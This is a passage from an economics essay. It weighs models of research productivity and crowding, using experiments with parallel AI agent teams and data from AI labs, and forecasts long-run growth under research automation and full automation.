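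| Case | β if λ = 1 | λ/β |
|---|---|---|
| Computer chips | 0.2 | 5 |
| US economy | 3 | 1/3 |
| Corn and soybeans | 6 to 7 | about 0.15 |

The economy-wide figure of one third averages over fields that differ by a factor of more than 30. If chips were the only input to chip research, a ratio of 5 would make explosive growth easy to achieve once machines did that research. Trammell and Korinek point out that the estimate of 5 assumes the chip industry gained nothing from advances made elsewhere, which is hard to believe because the industry depends on optics and chemistry.

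### How firm is one third?

The estimate of λ/β is only as reliable as the measure of research effort. Jones suspects that official figures miss a lot of this effort, such as the work of starting a new firm, and sees no obvious way to decide how much research in Germany, Japan or China should count towards American growth. He estimates that new ideas contribute about 1 per cent a year to US growth. If research effort grew by 3 per cent a year, λ/β is one third. If it grew by 2 per cent, the ratio is one half, and the benchmark formula for machine researchers then gives long-run growth equal to population growth, twice the usual figure. If it grew by 5 per cent, the ratio is one fifth and long-run growth is a quarter of population growth.

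Ekerdt and Wu (2024) argue that the average ability of researchers fell as a larger share of the population went into research. The first people to become researchers tend to be those best suited to it, and later recruits are more often people who would have done about as well in another job. Headcounts therefore exaggerate how fast effective research effort grew. Trammell and Korinek report that Ekerdt and Wu, after allowing for this, estimate λ/β at about 3/5.

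The ratio would be 3/5 instead of 1/3, with the same productivity growth, if effective effort had grown only five ninths as fast as measured effort, or about 2.4 per cent a year instead of 4.3. In the benchmark, automation would then raise long-run growth from 0.6 to 1.5 times population growth, compared with a rise from 1/3 to 1/2 under the usual estimate. Automated research would also avoid the problem that Ekerdt and Wu describe, because a company can run more copies of its most capable model instead of recruiting less able researchers.

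This correction looks like me­re bookkeeping, but it changes the forecast more than most disputes about theory do.

### Why the ratio leaves both exponents open

Even a better measure of research effort would not show whether both exponents are high or both are low, a problem that Trammell and Korinek raise.

Suppose λ is 1 and β is 3 in one economy, while λ is 0.01 and β is 0.03 in another, and research effort grows by 3 per cent a year in both. When technology grows by 1 per cent a year, push and drag are both 3 per cent a year in the first economy and both 0.03 per cent in the second, so they cancel in each. As long as this continues, the two economies produce identical records, and an economist would calculate the same ratio λ/β, one third, from either.

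Now let research effort jump tenfold overnight and then go on growing by 3 per cent a year.

| | λ = 1, β = 3 | λ = 0.01, β = 0.03 |
|---|---|---|
| Growth before the jump | 1% | 1% |
| Growth just after it | 10% | 1.02% |
| Extra technology after 10 years | 49% | 0.2% |
| Extra technology after 30 years | 85% | 0.7% |
| Extra technology in the very long run | 115% | 115% |

The last row is the same because the long-run gain depends only on λ/β, but the second economy needs thousands of years to reach it. In any forecast that people now alive could check, that economy behaves like one constrained by a hard limit on parallel research.

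Falling research productivity therefore rules out β = 0 only if λ is well above zero. If β is zero and λ is 0.01, a 23-fold rise in research effort raises the growth rate by about 3 per cent, say from 2 to 2.06 per cent a year, which is too small a change to detect in historical data.

The density of transistors on chips grew by about 35 per cent a year for decades, so a 3 per cent limit on annual growth cannot apply to every field separately. A low limit for the whole economy would need another explanation, such as fields with slow experiments holding back the rest.

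### Getting harder within a product

The product-level evidence is harder to reconcile with Schumpeterian models with product proliferation, which assume that constant effort on each product improves it at a constant rate. Jones writes that testing this assumption was one motive for studying individual products. The assumption failed at least for chips, where both the effort and the difficulty rose.

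*Resetting the Innovation Clock* accepts that finding. In the model of Aghion and colleagues, newcomers keep replacing exhausted products, so a study that follows the same product for 40 years would find β above zero whether or not β is zero for the economy.

The reply works only if the starting quality of new products rises with the average quality of existing ones. Otherwise each replacement would lose the improvements made to the old product, and lasting growth would come only from the increasing number of products.

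The paper's evidence comes from other studies. More recent cohorts of American factories have started out more productive than earlier ones. The number of firms has risen in line with population, and the number of research workers per firm has been roughly stable, as proliferation requires. About three quarters of US productivity growth between 2003 and 2013 came from firms improving products they already had. Aghion and colleagues argue that without the rising starting level, their model would contradict this last finding by attributing all long-run growth to new products.

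That counts against the semi-endogenous model that their own model becomes without the assumption, but not against semi-endogenous growth in general. Jones shows that the standard version can equally describe firms improving existing products, with each improvement harder than the last.

The paper's own numbers do not test its model either, because the paper chooses four parameters to match four facts, which guarantees an exact fit. The facts are consumption growth of 2 per cent a year, an average workplace of 18.1 employees, 8.7 per cent of workplaces closing each year, and the spread of workplace sizes. The model is somewhat off on a figure it was not fitted to: existing firms account for 89 per cent of growth, against 60 to 75 per cent in the empirical studies the paper cites. The paper attributes most of the gap to a simplifying assumption about how good new products are when they enter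 the market.

Two versions of a model by Aghion and colleagues both match growth of 2 per cent, but they disagree about whether a larger market permanently raises growth. Doubling the market permanently raises growth by 0.45 percentage points in the March 2025 version but has no permanent effect on growth in the January 2026 version. New products start at 10 per cent of average quality in the earlier version and 87 per cent in the later one, and firms run out of ideas after ten years in the earlier version and about four in the later one.

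The 2025 version also collects evidence that innovators respond to the size of their market. One study found that a 1 per cent larger market for a class of drugs brings 4 to 6 per cent more new drugs, though a later study with updated data put the figure at 0.23 per cent. After the US government extended Medicare to prescription drugs in 2006, new clinical trials rose by half. Incentives therefore affect where research goes and how much of it there is. A semi-endogenous model allows for that too, except that the result is a higher level of technology rather than a permanently higher growth rate. Aghion and colleagues call the empirical challenge of telling these two results apart "seemingly insurmountable", because economies adjust so slowly.

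### More patents without faster growth

All the estimates so far use productivity growth to measure how many new ideas researchers find. If productivity grows slowly, the estimated number is low, even if researchers found many ideas and something else held the economy back.

*Growth is Getting Harder to Find, Not Ideas* (Fort, Goldschlag and colleagues, 2026) separates finding ideas from turning them into growth. It links US patents to Census Bureau records of private employers from 1977 to 2021 and examines what research spending produced. The data reproduce the familiar puzzle that research spending rose threefold while growth in sales per worker stayed roughly flat.

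Patents per inflation-adjusted dollar of research rose. So did two measures meant to capture quality, citations by other firms and "breakthrough" patents. A firm's patents also became more responsive to its own research spending. In the late 1970s, 10 per cent more spending went with about 2.6 per cent more patents, and by the 2010s with about 4.8 per cent more. Among publicly listed firms alone, patents per dollar fell. Many earlier studies used only these firms or only manufacturers, so they may have missed innovation that was moving elsewhere. Manufacturers' share of breakthrough patents fell from 73 to 12 per cent.

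The paper finds no weakening in the link between innovation and firm growth. Firms whose patents grew faster also had faster growth in sales per worker, and this relationship was, if anything, strongest in the later years. But the growth left over after accounting for patents declined, and it was particularly low after 2002. Some force common to all firms slowed their growth whether or not they innovated.

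*AI and the Real Bottlenecks to Growth*, from the Economic Innovation Group, the think tank where one of the paper's authors works, suggests three possible obstacles to growth: ideas spread more slowly from leading firms to the rest, the labour force grows more slowly and starts fewer firms, and large companies use political connections against competitors. It concludes that millions of AI researchers might not bring a boom, because more ideas would not remove these obstacles.

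That is plausible, but the finding could also make automated research look more powerful. Suppose ideas added 1.5 per cent a year to growth and a drag from other forces subtracted 0.5. Measured growth would be 1 per cent. If research effort grew by 3 per cent a year, an economist would estimate λ/β at one third when it was really one half. With population growth of 1 per cent, the benchmark forecast for machine researchers would then be long-run growth of 0.5 per cent a year. If the drag ended, actual long-run growth would be 1 per cent. If it lasted, long-run growth would be zero, because the drag would also slow the accumulation of machines to do research.

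Patents are a debatable measure of ideas, because many valuable ideas never become patents and patent offices change their standards. Fort and colleagues also do not claim that their estimates are causal. In addition, a firm can grow by taking customers from its rivals. If innovation increasingly worked this way, patents would still predict which firms grow, but the rivals' losses would offset those gains in the total. Innovation itself might then cause part of the common drag.

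*The Rising Returns to R&D*, a 2025 working paper based on Census Bureau data for manufacturers from 1976 to 2018, finds that the return on a firm's research spending rose sharply. It also infers that research results became obsolete faster and that technological rivalry increased. A Schumpeterian model would predict these results in an economy where innovation is productive but innovators' leads are short. The paper covers only manufacturing, though, which accounts for a shrinking share of innovation.

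### Tests on national data

Older studies compared the theories directly, using decades of national research and productivity data. Semi-endogenous models predict that productivity growth follows the growth of research effort. Schumpeterian models with product proliferation predict that productivity growth follows research effort relative to the size of the economy, since a larger economy has more products to improve.

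Ha and Howitt (2007), in *Accounting for Trends in Productivity and R&D*, examined US data for the second half of the twentieth century. They concluded in favour of the Schumpeterian models because the growth of research effort had slowed without a matching slowdown in productivity growth, while research had stayed at a fairly stable share of the economy. Madsen (2008) ran similar tests on a group of rich countries and mostly agreed. Kruse-Andersen (2017), in *Testing R&D-Based Endogenous Growth Models*, built a model that contains both Schumpeterian and semi-endogenous theory as special cases and fitted it to US data for 1953 to 2014. His results favoured semi-endogenous theory, and his estimates imply that growth in output per worker will eventually fall to between zero and 1.1 per cent a year.

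Slow adjustment is a problem here too, as it is for *Resetting the Innovation Clock*. Suppose the growth of research effort drops from 6 to 3 per cent a year in an economy where λ/β is one third. Productivity growth should eventually fall from 2 to 1 per cent. After 50 years it will have fallen to 1.13 per cent if β is 3, but only to 1.83 per cent if β is 0.2 and 1.97 per cent if β is 0.03. Half a century of steady productivity growth alongside slowing research growth is therefore evidence against a semi-endogenous model with a high β, but provides very little evidence for or against one with a low β.

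A hard limit on parallel research predicts the same pattern, since growth near its maximum stays flat whether research effort grows quickly or slowly. The evidence Ha and Howitt offered for Schumpeterian growth therefore supports such a limit about equally well, but they did not include it among the theories they compared.

The tests also need a count of products, which no statistical office keeps. Researchers usually substitute a measure such as employment or total output. This assumes that the number of products grew at the rate Schumpeterian models require, which is much of what is in dispute.

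US productivity growth has not been completely flat, since it was lower in the 2000s than in the 1930s. This is the one fact that fits poorly with a hard limit, or with any model in which both exponents are near zero. A semi-endogenous model with a high β can explain the slowdown if research effort did not grow quite fast enough to keep growth steady. If both exponents are near zero, growth should barely change for centuries, so the slowdown must have come from something outside research, possibly the drag that Fort and colleagues find.

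### Observations that would separate the explanations

The models disagree most clearly about what happens after a large change. The table compares three economies: a semi-endogenous economy with λ = 1 and β = 3, an economy already close to a hard limit, and the Schumpeterian economy of *Resetting the Innovation Clock*.

| Change | Semi-endogenous | Close to a hard limit | Schumpeterian |
|---|---|---|---|
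| Far more research on the same products | Large jump in growth, which then fades | Almost no change | Faster improvement until the products run out of room |
| Far more research, with firms free to add products | Large jump in growth, which then fades | Almost no change | More products, each improving at the old rate |
| Population and research effort stop growing | Growth fades towards zero | Almost no change | Growth falls slightly, from 2% to 1.78% |
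| Lasting 10% subsidy for improving products | Temporary rise in growth | Almost no change | Growth rises by about half a percentage point for good |

Population is already growing more slowly in rich countries, but this test will take a long time. If research effort stopped growing, an economy growing at 1 per cent would take 33 years to slow to 0.5 per cent with a β of 3, and 500 years with a β of 0.2.

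A subsidy would give a quicker answer, but it would still take years. If it raised research effort by a fifth and λ/β is one third, technology in the semi-endogenous economy would end up about 6 per cent higher. An extra half a percentage point of growth a year would take more than 12 years to produce the same gain, and until then the two theories would be difficult to tell apart even with perfect data.

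Settling the first two rows depends more on better records than on waiting for more data. Researchers would have to track research effort for each product, including products that firms abandon, and record the quality of each new product when it first appears. If new products no longer started at a higher quality than their predecessors, the Schumpeterian explanation of lasting growth would fail. If research effort per product turned out to have risen many times over across most of the economy, as it did in chips, product proliferation could not explain why growth stayed flat.

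The historical record contains no case in which research effort rose tenfold within a year or two while everything else stayed much the same. The number of human researchers has grown by a few per cent a year, slowly enough for the difficulty of research, the variety of products and the rest of the economy to change along with it. A company with enough chips can move thousands of AI researchers onto one problem in an afternoon. If progress on that problem barely speeds up, that is evidence for severe crowding in the field, provided the company also checks that the researchers did not start working on more products.

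## Measuring how far research can run in parallel

Direct evidence on crowding comes from statistical estimates for human researchers and from experiments that assign different numbers of AI agents to the same problem. The estimates cover whole countries but mostly reflect gradual changes in research effort. The experiments vary the number of agents up to a hundredfold, though only on problems that take hours rather than years.

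### Crowding among human researchers

Economists often call crowding the "stepping on toes" effect. *Stepping on toes in the production of knowledge* (Sequeira and Neves, 2020) combined published estimates of how much new knowledge increases with research resources. The average crowding exponent was about 0.2. At that value, doubling research effort speeds up progress by 15 per cent, and increasing it tenfold speeds up progress by 58 per cent.

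Forecasts that set λ to one assume no crowding, and this assumption matters even if λ/β stays at one third. In the earlier example, a tenfold jump in research effort made technology 85 per cent more advanced after 30 years with λ at one, but it would make technology only 17 per cent more advanced with λ at 0.2.

The 0.2 is an average of estimates that vary between studies. Estimates tend to be higher when studies count research workers or allow for links between countries, and lower when they cover only rich countries. They are also higher with instrumental variables, a method that uses only changes in research effort with an outside cause. Errors in measuring research effort could explain this by pulling ordinary estimates down, so the true exponent may be above 0.2. Sequeira and Neves also find some publication bias, so the published estimates may be unrepresentative.

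Another approach is to look for inventions that several people made at about the same time. Gabrovski recalls that Alexander Bell and Elisha Gray filed for patents on the telephone within hours of each other in 1876. Patent examiners rejected all twelve claims in a 2012 application by Google because Yahoo, Microsoft and Comscore had made similar inventions. Such cases show that duplication happens, but not how common it is.

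With Gabrovski's parameters, his model of uncoordinated firms puts wasteful duplication at 39 per cent of innovation, and growth at two thirds of what it would be if firms could coordinate.

These figures also imply a crowding exponent of about 0.55. If there are x firms for each available project and each firm chooses at random, together they complete a share 1 − e^(−x) of the projects. Duplication of 39 per cent corresponds to an x of about 1.09, which leaves a third of the projects untouched. At that point, 1 per cent more firms complete about 0.55 per cent more projects. But even an unlimited number of firms could complete only 1.51 times as many projects as today, because they would run out of projects.

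| Research effort relative to today | Progress if λ stays at 0.2 | Progress if λ stays at 0.55 | Progress with a fixed set of projects |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.1 times | 1.02 | 1.05 | 1.05 |
| 2 times | 1.15 | 1.46 | 1.34 |
| 10 times | 1.6 | 3.5 | 1.51 |
| 1,000 times | 4.0 | 45 | 1.51 |

The last two columns agree for a 10 per cent increase but differ by a factor of 30 for a thousandfold increase, so data on small changes cannot show which to use, just as they could not reveal a 3 per cent maximum on growth. For a thousandfold increase, even the column with the lower exponent gives a higher figure than the last column. The last column has a maximum because Gabrovski assumes that each period offers a limited set of projects. If additional researchers could always think of new projects, there would be no maximum.

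When research effort takes 18 years to double, laboratories also have 18 years to develop the instruments and methods that let twice as many people work usefully. An estimate from such a period includes the benefit of these improvements, which a sudden jump in the number of researchers would not bring.

### Adding AI agents to one problem

In *Test-Time Compute Scales Better with Parallel Agent Teams*, Wang, Chen and colleagues (2026) gave up to 100 copies of a fairly small AI model 12 hours each on 12 tasks, such as speeding up code for graphics chips and formalising a mathematical proof. When the copies worked alone and only the best result counted, extra copies soon added little. Depending on the task, the first 20 copies achieved 60 to 94 per cent of the gain from about 100, and the first 50 achieved 81 to 100 per cent.

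According to the paper, this happens because the best of many random attempts improves very slowly as attempts are added. If scores follow a normal distribution, the best of 100 attempts averages 2.5 standard deviations above the mean, and the best of 100,000 averages 4.4. Increasing the number of agents a thousandfold therefore adds 1.9 standard deviations, less than the first hundred agents added.

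Agents did better when they could share discoveries on a forum. On a machine-learning task, teams of ten averaged 79.0 points, compared with 69.1 for the best of ten agents working alone. But on the four tasks where Wang and colleagues tried very large teams, scores fell when the team grew from 64 to 100 agents. Splitting the 100 agents into ten separate teams of ten raised scores by 8 to 30 per cent, probably because members of a large team converge on one solution, while separate teams keep trying different ones.

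So the number of agents that could usefully work on these problems depended on how the experimenters organised them. Dividing a team into ten is a small example of parallelisation technology, and an easy one, since it requires no new science.

Wang and colleagues also compared extra agents with extra time. On the machine-learning task, doubling an agent's time from six hours to 12 raised its average score from 52.0 to 52.7. Two agents working together for six hours, which is the same number of agent-hours, gained 5.4 points. If each step had depended on a long chain of earlier ones, the extra time should have helped more than the extra agent.

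That plateau may be due more to the agents than to the task. *Scaling Discovery Requires Forgetting* (Tan, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) found that agents stick to their own earlier attempts and make smaller and smaller changes. Teams of four that had stalled on a programming contest problem made 30 more attempts per agent. Teams that kept their history improved by 1.4 per cent, while those that discarded everything except their best solution improved by 9.2 per cent, at about 60 per cent of the cost. Much better solutions were still possible when the teams stalled, so the problem itself did not cause the plateau.

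Tan and colleagues also split a fixed budget among four agents working separately and compared them with a single agent that had the whole budget. The four agents did better on three of four tasks and equally well on the fourth, which was to improve a script that trains a small language model in five minutes. Even on that task, four agents working at once should finish in about a quarter of the time. But single agents tended to stall early, so some of the time saved is time a single agent would have spent without making progress.

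Evidence on how to coordinate agents is mixed:

- In *Stateless Language Agents* (2026), parallel workers repeatedly built the same feature unless an adviser assigned them different jobs.
- In *AReaL-RSI* (2026), agents that shared results and had specialised roles wrote code with 1.3 to 33.9 per cent less delay than agents that only shared results.
- In the experiments of Wang and colleagues, teams did worse when one agent acted as manager and assigned the work.

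The length of the experiment also affects the result. In *Stateless Language Agents*, which held the total budget fixed, larger groups of workers were 337 processor cycles behind the smallest group after a quarter of the budget, but finished within four cycles of it. A shorter experiment would have made larger groups look worse.

Agents have probably become better at parallel work during 2026, though no experiment has measured the change on a fixed set of tasks. In February, *ResearchGym* (2026) reported that agents that could run several training jobs at once did worse than agents that ran them one after another. The agents running parallel jobs spent their time fixing coordination failures, and in one case every job failed.

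*Language Model Teams as Distributed Systems* (2026) varied the structure of tasks by fixing in advance which subtasks had to wait for others. Larger teams were much faster on highly parallel tasks and hardly faster on highly serial ones. This confirms that Amdahl's law applies to teams of agents as it does to computer processors, but the experimenters chose how serial each task was, which is unknown for real research.

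Physical experiments are a harder test. In *ENPIRE* (2026), AI agents each controlled a robot, tested different ways of training it and copied successful methods from one another. Adding more pairs of agents and robots greatly reduced the time needed to find a method that worked reliably. But each agent had its own robot, so the result is weak evidence of how much a thousand agents could speed up research if they had to share one laboratory.

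### Why scores are a poor measure of crowding

Most of these tasks have a maximum score, so progress must eventually slow however the agents work. A flat curve may mean that extra agents are getting in each other's way, or that little improvement is left to find. Trammell wants experiments that separate these two effects, which correspond to λ and β respectively.

The formula fitted to the data can also rule out a hard limit by assumption. *AIRA_2* (2026) fits a scaling law to research agents in which performance depends on the logarithm of the number of agents multiplied by the logarithm of the time available. Under this law, performance approaches 100 per cent as the number of agents grows, however short the time. The law may predict the effect of going from four agents to eight quite well, but it cannot reveal a hard limit.

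Measuring the time needed to reach a fixed target avoids part of this problem. In the standard research equation, the time needed to move from one technology level to another with a constant research effort S is proportional to S^(−λ). The difficulty exponent β cancels out when small and large groups are compared, because both have to make the same improvements. So if 100 agents reach the target in a tenth of the time one agent needs, λ is 0.5.

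Progress in a fixed time is harder to interpret. Suppose λ is 0.5, β is 2, and one agent can make a process 10 per cent more efficient in a day. A hundred agents would make it 76 per cent more efficient. Measured in logarithms, that is only 5.9 times as much growth, because they soon reach the harder improvements. Ignoring β would give an estimate of 0.39 for λ.

A hard limit would also be easier to recognise from times. Beyond some number of agents, the time to the target would stop falling.

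### NanoGPT as a test bed

Trammell proposes using NanoGPT, a small language model that people compete publicly to train to a set level of performance as fast as possible. Between May 2024 and March 2026, contributors cut the training time on eight chips from 45 minutes to under 90 seconds through 77 successive improvements. The problem resembles real AI research, has a clear measure of success and has a detailed record of human effort.

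In Trammell's first design, increasingly large groups of AI agents try to improve NanoGPT training over a fixed period. The experimenter records the group size at which added agents mainly repeat others' work or get in their way, and whether better coordination tools raise that size. The effect of the tools matters as much for forecasts as the size itself, because if doubling spending on them doubles the number of agents that can work usefully, the limit may rise quickly enough to make little difference.

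The result will depend on whether each new agent is given its own chips. If a hundred agents share eight chips, they will spend most of their time waiting, and the experiment will measure a shortage of chips. An experimenter could test agents both with their own chips and with shared ones, since a company with many AI researchers may well be short of chips too.

Crowding would be easier to separate from difficulty if researchers tracked when each group passes a series of targets, as well as how far it gets by the end. The agents should also start from the latest record, because AI models may have learned earlier improvements from their training data.

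Trammell's second design uses the history of the competition to test whether teams could have found the past improvements at the same time or only in sequence. Suppose one change cuts training time by 10 per cent, a second also cuts it by 10 per cent, and together they cut it by 19 per cent. Neither change depends on the other, so two teams could have found them simultaneously. If instead the second change has no effect without the first, a team that tried it earlier would probably have discarded it.

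This design can overstate or understate how far research can run in parallel. An improvement may work on its own even though someone thought of it only because of an earlier one. But a large enough group could test changes in pairs and find two that work only together. The 77 changes form 2,926 pairs, which is few enough to test with short training runs, though larger combinations soon become too numerous. The history also includes only successful changes, so nobody knows how many failed ideas would have worked a year later.

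*The Automated LLM Speedrunning Benchmark* (2025) provides some of the tools for such tests. Agents tried to reproduce 19 NanoGPT records, with anything from no hints to a short paper describing the improvement. The 6,840 runs varied the model, the hints and the search method, but did not measure what happens when more agents work on the same record. An experimenter could adapt the benchmark by giving agents an early version of the code and asking them to find improvements that people made much later. If the agents often succeeded, those improvements probably did not have to wait for the ones made in between.

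NanoGPT is an imperfect guide to frontier AI research because it trains so quickly. At a minute and a half per run, a group could complete almost a thousand runs a day, one after another, whereas a large training run takes weeks or months. A NanoGPT experiment would therefore measure coordination well but would probably underestimate the delay from steps that must be done in order.

### What faster AI research reveals

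AI companies are already running an uncontrolled version of this experiment. OpenAI's September *Research acceleration* report (2026) estimates that in mid-August its research organisation used 3.1 days of agent work for every day of human work. If an agent's day counted the same as a person's, total effort would be 4.1 times the human effort alone. Progress would then be 4.1 times as fast if λ were one, but only a third faster if λ were 0.2. The comparison is crude, since people still set the priorities and more than half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours needed human intervention.

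OpenAI's November *Research acceleration* report (2026) estimates that in October agents completed 46 per cent of research tasks of two to four hours without help, up from 23 per cent in March. Success varied widely by type of work. Udinmwen's *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (2026) also reports a failure rate of 75 per cent on complex coding for inference, the running of trained models. These figures measure how capable each agent is, not whether the thousandth agent contributes as much as the first.

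OpenAI also counted experiments. In August the number per active experimenter was the highest since its records began in January 2025, but the company also had more computing power. More experiments do not necessarily mean more progress. When security rules restricted work on one class of models in August, the number of chips assigned to that work fell by 59 per cent in a week, but researchers moved so much other work onto the freed chips that total use hardly changed. We cannot tell from total chip use whether the replacement experiments were as valuable.

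Pretraining loss, the error a model makes when predicting unfamiliar text after the first stage of training, measures results more directly. Lower is better. *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026) gives OpenAI's figures for loss on its own code. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra and Denain, 2026), an analysis for the AI evaluation organisation METR, found that loss fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 until early 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that, 7.1 times as fast.

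The acceleration coincided with the growing use of agents, but it may have a more ordinary cause than automated research. According to *gw's Shortform* (gw, 2026), on the forum LessWrong, OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for two years, then solved the problem, and two years of human research reached its models at about the same time as larger training runs. On this view, the slow years and the fast months should be averaged together. Over the two years before the break and the nine months after it, loss fell by about 0.06 a year, less than three times the earlier pace.

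Progress can also come from better data. Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, trained small models with the methods and public data of each year from 2019 to 2025. Better data made training 12 times as efficient, compared with 3.7 times for better model designs. Finding and filtering data is research too, but a company can also buy more data.

Measures of progress disagree on when AI sped up. According to Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026), two broader indexes of AI capability show no break in trend like the one in OpenAI's loss. METR tentatively attributes the gap to differences in how well models use longer outputs. Kaplan (2026) points out in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that pretraining loss doesn't capture the effects of reinforcement learning, the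 later stage that teaches models to solve problems and write code. Epoch AI found an earlier acceleration in three of four capability measures. It coincided with the arrival of models that reason at length before they answer, but also with heavier reinforcement learning and more computation per answer.

To estimate λ from any of these records, one would first have to separate the effect of research effort from other causes of progress. Suppose research effort quadruples and the rate of progress doubles. If nothing else changed, λ is 0.5. If additional chips alone would have made progress 60 per cent faster, research effort accounts for only a further 25 per cent (1.6 × 1.25 = 2), and λ is about 0.16.

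The maximum speed of research at any time must be at least as high as the speed observed then. If loss really did fall seven times as fast in 2026, the pace of the previous years was not a fixed maximum for that kind of progress, though it may have been the fastest that the tools of those years allowed. The acceleration does not show that another thousand agents would add anything, because better chips, data or models could have produced it with the same number of researchers.

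OpenAI could test this more directly by randomly varying how many agents its research teams may run, while keeping each team's model and chips the same. The test would need to last for months, because an idea that looks good in a small experiment may fail in a large training run.

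## What each model implies for an automated economy

Tests on AI agents can show how well research runs in parallel, but a forecast for the whole economy also depends on whether people or machines make the goods. Under research automation, people still make them, so output cannot outgrow technology and population for long. Under full automation, machines can build more machines, which changes almost every forecast.

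The table shows long-run output growth in each case. The last column adds a natural resource, such as land, that is in fixed supply and earns 5 per cent of income.

| Model | Research automation | Full automation | Full automation with a scarce resource |
|---|---|---|---|
| Semi-endogenous | Steady if λ is below β and the population grows, hyperbolic if λ is above β | Hyperbolic | Hyperbolic if λ/β is above 1/20 |
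| Hard limit | Steady, at most f_max | Double-exponential | Steady, at most 20 × f_max |
| Schumpeterian, innovating still pays | Steady, faster or slower than before | Double-exponential | Steady, 20 × g_A |
| Schumpeterian, nobody innovates | No growth per person | Steady | Fades to zero |

### When machines build machines

In the simplest case that Trammell and Korinek consider, output under full automation is A × K. A is now the amount that one unit of machinery produces in a year, and some of that output is new machinery. If people invest a share s of output, and a share w of the machines wears out each year, output grows at the rate

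g_Y = g_A + s × A − w

Suppose s × A is 10 per cent and w is 5 per cent. Without new technology, output would still grow by 5 per cent a year, because a shortage of workers no longer holds it back. If technology improves at a hard limit of 3 per cent a year, output growth starts at 8 per cent. Since s × A then doubles about every 23 years (ln 2/0.03), output growth rises to 18 per cent after 23 years and 38 per cent after 46. After 50 years, technology is only 4.5 times its starting level, but output is about 40,000 times its starting level.

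Under full automation, a hard limit on parallel research caps how fast each machine improves but not how fast output grows, because the number of machines can grow faster and faster.

This result holds only if research keeps improving machines' ability to make other machines. Trammell and Korinek expect it to, because once labour is no longer scarce, improving machines is more valuable than improving other products. If research only improved medicines and films, s × A would stay at 10 per cent and the stock of machines would grow at a constant rate.

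People might also respond to rising incomes by saving less. Trammell and Korinek show that this cannot stop growth from accelerating under the usual assumptions about savers. It could do so only if people's willingness to postpone consumption fell quickly enough as they got richer.

Another possibility is that machines become able to build other machines but cannot fully replace people in making consumer goods and services. In one version, consumption grows at a fixed fraction of the growth rate of capital. If that fraction is one third and the stock of machines grows 18 per cent a year, consumption grows 6 per cent a year.

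In the semi-endogenous model, full automation makes growth hyperbolic however quickly ideas get harder to find, as long as λ is above zero. The number of machines grows exponentially even if technology stands still, so research effort also grows exponentially and technology keeps advancing. Better technology then speeds up the growth in machines, and so in research effort. With λ at 1, β at 3, technology initially growing at 1 per cent and the same machines as before, output growth rises from 6 to 13 per cent after 30 years and becomes infinite after a little over 60.

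An economy whose technology growth jumps straight to a 3 per cent limit grows faster than 3 per cent for the first few decades. Its growth after 30 years is 23 per cent. The model with the more dramatic long-run growth therefore does not always give the higher forecast for the next generation.

### A scarce resource

Add a resource in fixed supply, W, that earns 5 per cent of income:

Y = A × K^0.95 × W^0.05

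Doubling the machines now raises output by only 93 per cent, because twice as many machines have to share the same land. In the long run machines grow at the same rate as output, so

g_Y = g_A + 0.95 × g_Y, which gives g_Y = g_A/0.05 = 20 × g_A

If g_A is 1 per cent, output grows by 20 per cent a year. If g_A reaches a limit of 3 per cent, output grows by 60 per cent a year. The same formula describes today's economy if labour is the fixed factor and machines earn a third of income, but output growth is then only 1.5 times g_A. Output growth of 2 per cent with a constant population therefore corresponds to a g_A of 1.33 per cent in this formula, and the same technological progress would raise output by about 27 per cent a year after full automation.

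These are long-run figures, and the economy may take more than a century to reach them. The next table again starts with s × A at 10 per cent and w at 5 per cent. Growth rates are continuously compounded.

| g_A | Scarce resource | At the start | After 30 years | After 100 years | Long run |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | No | 6% | 9.5% | 23% | Double-exponential |
| 1% | Yes | 5.8% | 7.9% | 13% | 20% |
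| 3% | No | 8% | 23% | 199% | Double-exponential |
| 3% | Yes | 7.8% | 18% | 49% | 60% |

If machines were much better at copying themselves, economic growth would fall towards the same long-run rate. Suppose g_A is 1 per cent and the stock of machines initially grows by 100 per cent a year. Output growth then starts at 96 per cent, is still 46 per cent after 30 years, and eventually approaches 20 per cent. A forecast of the next few decades therefore depends more on how quickly machines can build more machines than on the factor of 20.

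That factor is also sensitive to the resource share. It would be 50 if the share were 2 per cent and 10 if the share were 10 per cent. Trammell and Korinek cite an estimate that the share is below 5 per cent and not noticeably rising.

The formula keeps the resource's share of income fixed, which assumes that machines can always replace some of the resource. If they can't, that share rises until the resource alone determines output. Growth then depends on how fast technology raises the output from each unit of the resource, so a hard limit on research again limits output. Trammell and Korinek think this is unlikely in the foreseeable future, since people use energy at less than one five-thousandth of the rate at which sunlight delivers it to the earth's surface. But if output and energy use both grew by 20 per cent a year, energy use would increase 5,000-fold in less than 50 years.

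A resource constraint of the first kind does not easily slow growth in the semi-endogenous model. Under this constraint, machines are proportional to A^20 in the long run, so research effort raises progress by a factor of A^(20λ), while rising difficulty lowers it by a factor of A^β. Growth is hyperbolic if 20λ exceeds β, which means λ/β must exceed 0.05. A ratio of one third is well above that threshold, as is the 0.15 that Bloom and colleagues' figures imply for crops.

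### Who pays for research and who keeps the profits

Under full automation, anyone with money to invest can buy machines that build more machines. Trammell and Korinek point out that the interest rate then has to match the return on those machines, so research has to compete with a much more profitable investment than it does now.

In the earlier example of the entry condition, an innovation costs 1 and earns a profit of 0.15 a year. With an interest rate of 5 per cent, a better product arrives every ten years. If machines return 20 per cent, even a permanent lead would be worth only 0.15/0.20 = 0.75, which is less than the innovation costs, so nobody would innovate.

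This changes if profits grow with the economy. Suppose the innovator's profit rises by 15 per cent a year because its customers are getting richer that fast. The investor then subtracts this growth from the 20 per cent interest rate, which leaves an effective discount rate of 5 per cent, and innovation continues at the old pace.

Whether technology keeps improving depends on whether innovators' profits keep up with output. Profits may fall behind if rivals quickly match new products or if owners of land and energy take most of the gain.

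If innovation stopped, a fully automated economy would still grow steadily by building machines, unless a resource was scarce. With a scarce resource, each drop of 0.1 percentage points in the rate of innovation, g_A, lowers the long-run growth of output by two percentage points.

All of this assumes that rival firms pay for research and have to recover the cost. If a government paid for the research and gave away the results, it would not need to recover the cost, and the forecast would depend only on how research works, as in the first two rows of the grid. A single company that owned both the research machines and most of the factories would keep more of the benefit than rival firms would, because it would not lose its customers to the next innovator, but it might still delay products that would replace its own.

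### How published forecasts treat these forces

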